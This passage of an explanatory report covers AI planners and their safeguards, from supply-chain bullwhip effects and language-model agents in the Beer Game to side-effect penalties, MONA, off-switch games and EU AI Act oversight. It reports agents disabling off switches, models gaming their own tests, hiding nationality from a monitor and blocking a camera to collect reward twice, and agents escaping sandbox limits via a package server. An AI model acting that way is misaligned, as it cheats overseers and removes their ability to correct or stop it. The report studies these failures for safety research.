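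Amazon rejects the report's main premise and accuses the committee of twisting information to fit a false story. It argues that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as its warehouses became more productive, and says they have not in recent years. This is weak evidence against a link, because better equipment and training could have reduced injuries by more than the extra speed added. Soteria compared the same company with and without the pressure, but the pandemic also changed much else about warehouse work, so the study doesn't prove how large the effect is. The injury figures are for 2023 and don't reflect any changes Amazon has made since.

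Speed requirements seem likely to contribute to the harm to health, but there is little evidence for the inference that a planner plays a role. The policy Soteria tested was discipline for slow work, which requires only a target and a rule, regardless of who or what set the target.

### How a chain magnifies a small change

A planner can also cause problems for companies and workers it has no direct contact with. Shops order from wholesalers, wholesalers from distributors and distributors from factories, and each company sees only the orders it receives. When customers buy a little more, the increase in orders tends to get larger at each stage. This is called the bullwhip effect.

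Suppose that customers buy 100 crates a week and each company keeps two weeks' supply in stock. Each assumes that next week's orders will equal this week's. When orders rise, it has to pass on the increase and also buy enough to raise its stock, so it orders

this week's orders + 2 × (this week's orders − last week's orders)

Now customers start to buy 110 crates a week and never change again.

| Crates per week | Before | First week | Second week |
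|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 190 | 70 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 370 | 0 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 910 | 0 |

Ten extra crates sold at the till have led to 810 extra at the factory, followed by a week with no production. In the second week the distributor has far too much stock and would send some back if it could. The factory's workers might work overtime one week and have no shifts the next. If the crates contained medicine, a company that had cut its orders to zero could run out when demand picked up again.

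No company in the chain has acted foolishly, since a planner that used the latest order as its forecast and minimised its own costs would order in much the same way. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* attributes the effect to interactions between players who reason to different depths, but in this example it occurs without any such difference, because all four companies use the same rule, which triples any change. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests language models as inventory managers, measures the effect with a similar ratio, between the variability of demand at one stage and at the next.

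Sharing information reduces over-ordering. If every company could see what customers were buying, each would know that demand had risen by only 10 crates and that it needed 20 more in stock. The shop would order 130, the wholesaler 150 and the distributor 170, and the factory would make 190 instead of 910. Croson and Donohue (2006) found that sharing information about stocks reduced the swings among human players but did not end them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats their experiment with language models in place of people.

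### Language models in the Beer Game

The usual test of this problem is the Beer Game, which researchers at MIT developed in the 1960s. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. They can't talk to each other, shipments take about two weeks, and the team has to meet demand at the lowest total cost of storage and shortages. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each role to a language-model agent and compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Earlier studies suggest that experienced managers play about as well as students.

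The agents did well on average. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, had costs 77% lower. GPT-4o mini, an older model, had costs about twice as high as the students'. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 broke the rules by placing invalid orders in more than a quarter of cases.

Results differed widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Long and colleagues played the 25-week game 30 times with each model, using the same customer demand and instructions each time.

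| Model | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

The percentages imply that the students' average cost was roughly 6,000 to 7,000. GPT-5 mini therefore had a lower average cost than the students, but its worst run cost more than a typical student team's.

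Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. In the ordinary bullwhip, orders swing from week to week within one game. For the agent bullwhip, they measure how much an agent's order in a given week differs between runs with identical demand. The shop's orders hardly varied, while the distributor's and the factory's varied most. By the rule in the crates example, if the shop's order differed by 5 crates between two runs, the factory's production would differ by 135. The differences also grew during the game, because an odd order in week 3 leaves too much or too little stock in week 5, which the agent then has to react to. The agents didn't become steadier with more experience within a game, and the same may be true of the agents that ran simulated vending machines.

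A standard remedy for erratic models is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. This failed here, even with 100 answers per order. Long and colleagues attribute the errors more to the lack of a sound ordering policy than to random noise. The models overreact to unfilled orders and fail to account for goods already on their way, so asking again mostly repeats the mistake.

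More information didn't always help. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered every model's costs by 7% to 38%. A five-week history with an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current figure alone. Information about stock levels, which helps human players, often made the agents' swings worse.

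Two other remedies worked. Training the models on simulated supply chains, with a reward for keeping the whole chain's costs low, improved reliability most. This replaces each agent's local objective with a shared one, but it requires cost data from a company's suppliers and customers, which competitors in a real chain may not want to share. A simpler remedy, a budget that no order could exceed, cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, and Llama's results also varied less between runs. The budget works because it stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing a huge order.

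The Beer Game is much simpler than a real supply chain, which has several suppliers for most goods, long-term contracts and people who can phone each other. It is reasonable evidence that a chain of agents can be unstable even when each performs well on average, but it doesn't show how often this would hurt anyone. The budget also has a drawback that can't be seen in the game, because a limit that blocks an excessive order for insulin would also block a large order that a clinic needed.

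## Limits built into the planner

The order budget that steadied the agents in the Beer Game only stopped them from placing certain orders, and left their objective and forecasts unchanged. Researchers have proposed limits for most parts of a planner, and most of these limits make it somewhat worse at its task. Whether a limit is worth having depends on the harm it prevents, which may come from a goal that leaves something out, a wrong prediction, or a planning horizon long enough to include the agent's own shutdown.

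### Hard constraints

The courier's engineer had to guess how large to make the penalties she added to fix the van's objective. Any lateness penalty smaller than 30 minutes would have left the van on route C, which is late only one time in ten.

A hard constraint spares the engineer this guess. Suppose she drops the penalty for lateness and instead forbids any route with more than a 5% chance of missing the deadline. Route C has a 10% chance, so the van rules it out, however quick it is. Route A counts as 30 minutes and route B, which passes the school, counts as 34 with the school penalty included, so the van takes A. But passing the school is still only penalized, not forbidden, so if roadworks slowed route A to 34.5 minutes, the van would take B and drive past the school again.

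For decisions that unfold over several steps, the equivalent is a constrained decision process, which adds a limit to the sum of rewards that the agent maximises:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E means the average over what might happen, t counts the steps, and R and γ are the reward and the discount factor, as before. C is the cost that the designer wants to limit, and d is the most she will accept. For the van, C is 1 if the parcel is late and 0 if not, and d is 0.05.

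Because the limit applies to an average, the van could meet it by tossing a coin between routes A and C. It would then be late 5% of the time and take 28.5 minutes on average, which is faster than route A. But whenever the coin picked route C, the customer would face a 10% chance of a late parcel. To rule out route C, the engineer has to apply the limit to each route separately.

A constraint also depends on the accuracy of the estimate it tests. Suppose the company has data from only 20 trips on route C. If trips on that route are late one time in ten, there is a 39% chance that at most one of the 20 was late, and the van would then treat the route as safe enough.

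A runtime shield is a separate program that checks each action just before the system carries it out and blocks forbidden ones. Shields are most dependable when they need to know little about the scene. For example, a shield that kept the Cruise car still after any impact until remote staff had checked the scene would probably have prevented the dragging, because the software did record an impact. It would also have left more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps.

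In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the example of software that manages a data centre's workloads and can take any action within fixed safety limits. They warn that such limits suit settings where people know which actions are dangerous and where there are few ways to reach a given outcome. OpenAI's agents, which got online through a package server, had many ways to reach a given outcome.

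Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Conservative Agency*, that one can't count on a designer to list every relevant constraint. An engineer who forgot the school when writing the objective could forget it again when writing the constraints.

### Penalties for side effects

Turner and colleagues propose a penalty that doesn't require anybody to list the side effects. Breaking a vase or injuring a worker gets in the way of many different goals, probably including the one the designer should have specified. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and charges it for any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

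R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still earn on extra goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for reaching a door, and a crate is in the way. If the robot does nothing, it could earn 10 on each of three extra goals. Pushing the crate into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, changes these figures to 10, 4 and 7. The changes add up to 9, which is 0.3 of the original total of 30. Multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.2. Going round the crate changes the figures to 10, 10 and 9, for a penalty of about 0.02. The robot therefore goes round, even though it was given no rule about crates.

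Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with one thing to avoid.

| What the agent had to avoid | Ordinary agent | Penalty for losses only | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | failed | passed | passed |
| Bumping into a person | failed | passed | passed |
| Disabling its off switch | failed | failed | passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | passed | passed | passed |
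| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed |

An agent that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty for losses alone does nothing to discourage it. This is a reason to also penalise an agent for becoming more able to achieve its goals, even though that seems odd.

The planners in the table had perfect models of their worlds. A version that learned without a model, and compared only the next step, failed the off-switch test. Disabling the switch now looks almost the same as doing nothing in that comparison, because an agent that does nothing can still disable the switch a moment later. With the penalty strength λ above 1, the same version did not reach its goal in any of the worlds, because reaching it ended the episode and the agent could then no longer achieve any of the extra goals.

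The method later worked in a harder setting. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it on four tasks from SafeLife, which is based on the Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With only a single random extra goal, the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead.

The penalty wouldn't necessarily protect the school, though, because driving past it hardly changes what the van can do afterwards unless the van hits somebody. Harm to people increases the penalty only if it affects the agent's own options, so a planner that recorded a driver's every stop might receive almost no penalty.

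Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the random goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other program that gives an action a score. The agent pays λ times the total difference between the overseers' scores for its action and their scores for a cautious alternative. The method also adjusts λ after every step:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

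Here α is the violation rate the operator will accept, the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast λ changes. With η at 0.1 and α at 10%, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ settles when about one step in ten is a violation.

Overman and Bayati tried this on text adventure games that offer unethical shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played while five copies of a smaller model watched for problems such as dishonesty and harm. They ran one of the games ten times, for 100 steps each.

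| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

Removing about two fifths of the violations did not measurably reduce the reward, which varied a good deal between runs. Getting violations close to 5% reduced the reward by about a quarter. Another copy of the model that was playing counted the violations, so the counts may miss those the model can't detect. In a test on programming tasks, weaker models also kept a stronger model close to the chosen rate when it had instructions to plant security flaws, though it solved fewer tasks.

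A target rate makes sense for frequent, minor violations. Overman and Bayati concede that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, because λ rises only after something has gone wrong. If a company's agents broke into another firm's servers even once, the increase would come too late to prevent the harm.

### Choosing at random among good plans

The optimizer's curse comes from always taking the plan that looks best. In 2015, the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which is a set of plans that people consider reasonably safe, with a probability for each. It ranks these plans by predicted value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random.

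Choosing at random limits the expected harm to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, because no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was there. Suppose the company's drivers use 1,000 routes equally often, and one of these crosses a pedestrian square. If the van's model badly underestimates the time it takes to cross the square, an ordinary planner will take that route on every trip. A quantilizer with q at 1% picks at random from the ten routes with the best forecasts, so it has at most a one in ten chance of crossing the square on each trip.

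In the town where true journey times vary, the planner that chose the route with the best forecast out of 1,000 needed 24.2 minutes on average. A planner that picked at random from the top ten would need about 25.2 minutes, a moderate increase, but its forecast would be off by about 8.5 minutes instead of more than 10.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. The obvious source is what people have done before, but a food-delivery platform's fastest recorded trips would include many by riders who rode against traffic. A quantilizer that kept the fastest 1% of trips could pick mostly illegal routes. The risk also accumulates with repetition. A van with a one-in-ten chance of crossing the square on each trip will probably do so within ten trips.

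Somebody also has to choose the quantilizing agent's threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong, takes the threshold as given and leaves open how the agent might set it itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weaker optimisation is worthwhile, because it restricts the agent's planning even where there is no danger.

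### Short horizons with approval of each step

In the shutdown example, an agent that looked fewer than 15 steps ahead left its switch alone. Shortening the horizon is therefore a simple safeguard, but a van that looks only one junction ahead may never find the customer. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, shortens the horizon in training and gets the foresight from an overseer. The agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

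r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's judgment of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an early action with the rewards that follow later, and MONA doesn't. The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick that pays off five steps later, unless the overseer happens to approve of the preparation.

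Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three experiments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote code and earned reward when the code passed its own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by bad code. It earned high reward but scored low on independent tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code.

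In the loan experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing, but when the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's decisions got much worse. The MONA version decided about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

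In the third experiment, an agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents with a longer horizon blocked the camera with one of the boxes, then pushed both in and collected the reward twice. A fully short-sighted agent with accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even when the approval was very inaccurate, the researchers found a horizon at which it did the task without cheating.

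MONA depends on the overseer judging a step before seeing how it turns out. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the score of the result served as the approval. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries that steered the copy towards the applicant's nationality. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that just prints the expected answers. And the agent still has a reason to impress the overseer.

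An agent trained with MONA misses any good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and fix cheating before it did catastrophic harm. The July 2026 incident weakens that argument, since OpenAI noticed the attack only after it had ended. MONA might have removed some of the rewards that taught OpenAI's models to cheat, if the overseers had recognised the probing as cheating.

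### Uncertainty about the objective

The agent in the shutdown example knew exactly what it was after. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, in which case the person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

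Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. The formula subtracts the better of acting and switching off from the value of waiting.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs one time in five |
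|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A person who never errs stops the robot exactly when its action is bad, so waiting for that person is at least as good as acting, however confident the robot is, and better if it has any doubt. With a fallible person, the robot waits when it is 60% sure and goes ahead without waiting when it is 95% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that going ahead is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot will ignore an adult in the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

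The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has a program that will delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the program works with.

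| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best answer is yes on the new version and no on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average is 1.75, because she can infer from the question that it has the new program. So the best assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

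In this example, the assistant can solve the problem by saying which program it has. The user can then decide correctly in all four cases, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that an assistant can always defer if it can tell the person everything it has observed. But they find that letting it tell the person only part of this can make it defer less. This matters for language-model agents, whose records may be too long for anyone to read before answering.

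These results are about idealised players and don't explain how to train a language model so that its goal really is the user's good and it is unsure about the right things. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, goes further and imagines agents that cannot read part of their own objective and lose points if they learn it, but he thinks the idea probably can't be tested yet.

### Checking the plan with a separate program

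In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues use the language model only to suggest plans. In their LLM-Modulo design, separate programs called critics check each plan, and a controller sends their objections back to the model, which tries again. Hard critics check questions with definite answers, such as whether every action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and may be language models. The system accepts a plan only if every hard critic approves it.

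With an existing plan checker as the critic, success rose to 82% within 15 rounds on block-stacking problems and to 70% on logistics problems. It reached only about 10% on the "mystery" version of the block problems, because the model seldom suggested a plausible plan. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) applied the design to planning trips through three to ten cities, with critics that checked the length of each stay, the available flights, and whether the traveller would be in the right city for each event.

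| Model | Correct trips, model alone | Correct trips, with critics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.4% | 47% |

Reasoning models also benefit from checkers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired OpenAI's o1 with checkers and reached up to 94% on harder graph-colouring problems, where neighbouring points must get different colours. A smaller, cheaper model in the same loop sometimes did as well or better.

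Newer language models solve nearly all of the PlanBench problems without help, which weakens the claim that language models can't plan. A checker is still useful, because the user of a model that is right 97% of the time doesn't know which plans are in the other 3%.

As with A*, though, the guarantee holds only for the world as the checker's model describes it.

Recent work applies the idea to agents that use software tools. *Soteria* (2026) turns a plan's requirements into logical conditions and uses Dafny, an automated proof program, to check them before the agent starts. It rejects a plan that might call a tool with invalid inputs or get stuck halfway. It treats each sub-plan as a single tool with stated requirements and results, so the proof of the main plan can leave out the sub-plan's details. It also enforces rules while the plan runs.

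*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a trade-off between model checking and asking a language model to judge the plan. Model checking goes through every state that a plan could reach, so it becomes impractical as plans get longer. Asking a language model is easier, but one such method had a recall of at most 90%, so it missed at least a tenth of what it should have caught. The survey also warns that a model that produces an unsafe plan can justify the plan when asked to criticise it.

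### Predicting without planning

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggest building powerful systems that don't pursue goals in the world. They call such a system a Scientist AI. It would explain observations and answer questions, and people could use it for research, as a check on the actions of AI agents, and to help build more capable AI more safely.

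The proposal includes ways to keep the system from becoming an agent. Its training objective would not depend on what happens when it interacts with the world, so changing the world would earn it no reward. Developers could also restrict it to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen in an imagined case, so that its answers have less opportunity to influence real events. In the courier example, the system would estimate how long each route takes and how likely it is to endanger someone, and a person would choose the route.

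This removes the agent from the shutdown example, since nothing in the system earns points by continuing to run. Planning remains, because the person who compares the answers and picks the best is now doing the search. If she asks about 1,000 routes and takes the one with the lowest predicted time, her choice is still subject to the optimizer's curse and may be bad in ways her question didn't cover. A company could also automate her part with a short loop of code, which would turn the predictor back into a planner, and it would have a strong reason to, since customers pay for agents that finish the job. The paper is also only a proposal, and someone would have to build such a system to get evidence that it stays free of goals at very high capability.

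### Costs and coverage

| Limit | Cost in performance | Failures it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints and shields | often small, but sometimes no permitted plan remains | omitted goals that somebody has listed |
| Side-effect penalties | grows with their strength | omitted goals that nobody has listed, and disabling the off switch |
| Quantilizers | gives up the best plans | wrong predictions and omitted goals, if the base distribution is safe |
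| MONA | gives up strategies the overseer can't recognise as good | long horizons |
| Uncertainty about the objective | time spent waiting for people | omitted goals, and disabling the off switch |
| Separate verifiers | extra computing, often repaid by better plans | invalid plans, if the verifier's model is right |
| Scientist AI | gives up acting without people | long horizons |

Some of these drawbacks are easier to accept than others. A company has good reason to add a verifier that makes its product work better, and a courier may not mind if a quantilizer adds a minute to each trip. MONA and Scientist AI reduce an agent's usefulness most when customers are paying for its long-range planning, so competition will probably discourage their use where they would matter most.

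Built-in limits help least when the planner's predictions are wrong. A quantilizer limits how often a planner exploits its own errors, but constraints, side-effect penalties and verifiers all evaluate a plan using some model of the world, often the planner's own. A rule in Uber's software against driving into anyone's path would not have saved the woman killed in Tempe, because the software predicted her path wrongly until it was too late to stop.

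## Human oversight and the law

When a planner's built-in limits fail, the last protection is often a person who can correct or stop it, and European law relies heavily on such people. How well they can protect others depends on what they can see and how much time they have to act. The woman in Tempe died even though an operator sat behind the wheel.

### Five points where a person can step in

| Point | What the person does | What the person needs |
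|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | writes or approves the objective | knowledge of the people the plans may affect, and the power to change the objective later |
| Approving the plan | reads the plan before the agent starts | a readable plan that matches what the agent will do, and time to consider others |
| Approving an action | allows or refuses a single step | few enough requests to think about each one |
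| Monitoring | watches the agent at work | alerts that stand out, and an idea of what normal behaviour looks like |
| Stopping | halts the agent | enough warning, a control the agent can't disable, and a safe state to stop in |

The person who sets the goal has the most time but must imagine what the search will find. The courier's engineer might have thought of the school if she had driven route B herself.

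A delivery route is easy to approve because it fits on a map. A language-model agent may present a ten-line plan and then change it after the first error message, so the approval covers only the original plan. The company can require a new approval for every change, but the reviewer is then approving single actions, each of which may look harmless on its own. For example, OpenAI's staff might well have said yes if asked whether an agent could leave a note on a package server.

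Monitoring takes more time than most companies can spare. The agents on OpenAI's message board sent over 70,000 messages and files in six days. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 583 hours, or about 12 people reading eight hours a day. Software can pick out the suspicious messages, but people still have to interpret them. In June the alert reached the staff on call, but they didn't understand it.

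A stop button helps only if stopping is safe. A car that halts in a motorway lane endangers others, so Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over. Human control can also make things worse, as when the Meituan station managers gave riders more orders than the software allowed.

### How often reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with about 3% for students without one. Many also followed wrong advice from the aid when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

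Expertise helps less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
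| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures can be used to estimate when a reviewer improves on the machine. Let p be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × w

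For the very experienced radiologists, c is 0.455 and w is 0.177, so review helps only if the machine is wrong in more than 28% of cases. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is 51%. Both thresholds assume that people would behave the same way with a better machine, but they would probably trust it more and check it less.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better where people alone outperformed the AI. If a planner were right 97% of the time, its reviewer could make very few mistakes before the two together did worse than the planner alone.

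But some errors are worse than others. Suppose the courier's reviewer can only replace a route with a slower, safer one. A needless change delays the van by a few minutes, while a justified one may prevent an injury. Such review may be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of wrong decisions.

Rare errors are especially hard to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reviewers of a reliable planner are also looking for rare errors, and improving the planner makes the remaining errors rarer and harder to catch.

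Users of language-model agents also stop checking each step. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users of its programming agent let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent. Anthropic's figures don't show how many harmful actions either group caught.

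Some interface designs reduce automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these interfaces than with explanations alone, but they liked these interfaces least. A company that wants its dispatchers to work quickly has little reason to choose them.

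### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 policies, most of which let governments use algorithms as long as a person keeps some role in the decision. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm.

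Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could go ahead. Under this rule, Uber would have had to show that an operator who watches a car drive itself for hours still notices a pedestrian in time.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash supports his worry about responsibility. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

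Still, Green's evidence counts mainly against using oversight as the only safeguard. An official who catches few errors in advance can correct one when somebody complains. Foodinho's riders needed someone who could do this, because a rider who has lost an account knows a great deal about the case that isn't in the software. A reviewer who hears from the person affected is also better informed than one who sees only a recommendation on a screen.

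### Does a planner count as AI in the EU?

The EU AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) requires, among other things, that the system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. An explanatory recital excludes systems that only execute rules people wrote. A planner should meet this requirement because it finds a route that nobody wrote down.

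Paragraph 39 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) supports this reading. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, along with expert systems and symbolic reasoning. But paragraph 42 excludes software that speeds up or approximates well-established optimisation methods. Paragraph 48, on classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly), gives the example of "a chess program using a minimax algorithm with heuristic evaluation functions". This paragraph appears under the heading of systems outside the definition, though it does not state outright that the program is not AI.

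These paragraphs pull in different directions when one applies them to actual planners.

| Planner | Reason to count it as AI | Reason to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| A* on a road map | searches a map that people encoded | uses a heuristic and a method from 1968 |
| STRIPS | reasons with logical statements | uses a method from 1971 |
| Chess by minimax with a hand-written scoring formula | searches positions using encoded rules | the Commission's own example |
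| AlphaZero | learned from its own games | none |
| Dispatch planner with learned travel times | learns from data and makes decisions | uses learned estimates inside an optimisation |

The Commission's reasons for the exclusions don't settle these cases. It mentions that the chess program needs no learning from data, yet it counts early medical expert systems as AI, and they didn't learn from data either. It also treats long use of a method as a sign that a system only does basic data processing, which would exclude expert systems too. The chess program Stockfish has scored positions with a small neural network since 2020, so it probably became an AI system that year, although it still searches by minimax and only plays chess.

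The last row of the table matters most. Paragraph 44 excludes a satellite system that predicts network traffic with machine learning and uses the predictions to allocate bandwidth. A dispatch planner that predicts delivery times and allocates riders has much the same structure. A platform could therefore argue that its planner is only an optimisation tool and is not covered by the Act, even though the planner decides how people work.

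That argument is probably weak, because the Commission limits the exclusion to adjustments that improve a system's computing performance, and a dispatch planner's learned estimates change its decisions. The Commission also writes that no list can settle such questions automatically and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until the court does, whether the Act covers a planner will depend partly on the technique it uses, although its risk class depends on what it is used for.

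### How the Act assigns a risk class

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers products that already need safety approval by an outside body, such as lifts and medical devices, and the AI components that keep them safe. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, including parts of critical infrastructure (point 2) and the management of workers (point 4). On 19 May 2026, the Commission published its interpretation of these rules in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

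How a system chooses its actions doesn't affect whether it is high-risk under Annex III. A reflex agent and a planner with the same high-risk use belong to the same class, provided both count as AI systems. The European Commission also writes in the draft that human involvement doesn't affect the class, because it doesn't change what the system is for. High-risk systems must have human oversight, and a company can't avoid the class by adding a person to approve the output.

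Providers can exempt a listed system if they judge that it only does something minor, such as sorting documents or preparing material for a later decision. They cannot exempt a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as someone's reliability or performance at work.

Neither route covers driverless cars in the ordinary way. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules, which lawmakers are to align with the Act's requirements later. The Act's oversight rules would therefore not have applied directly to the Uber or Cruise cars, even in Europe.

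The guidelines were still a draft in mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, though national authorities will probably use it as a starting point.

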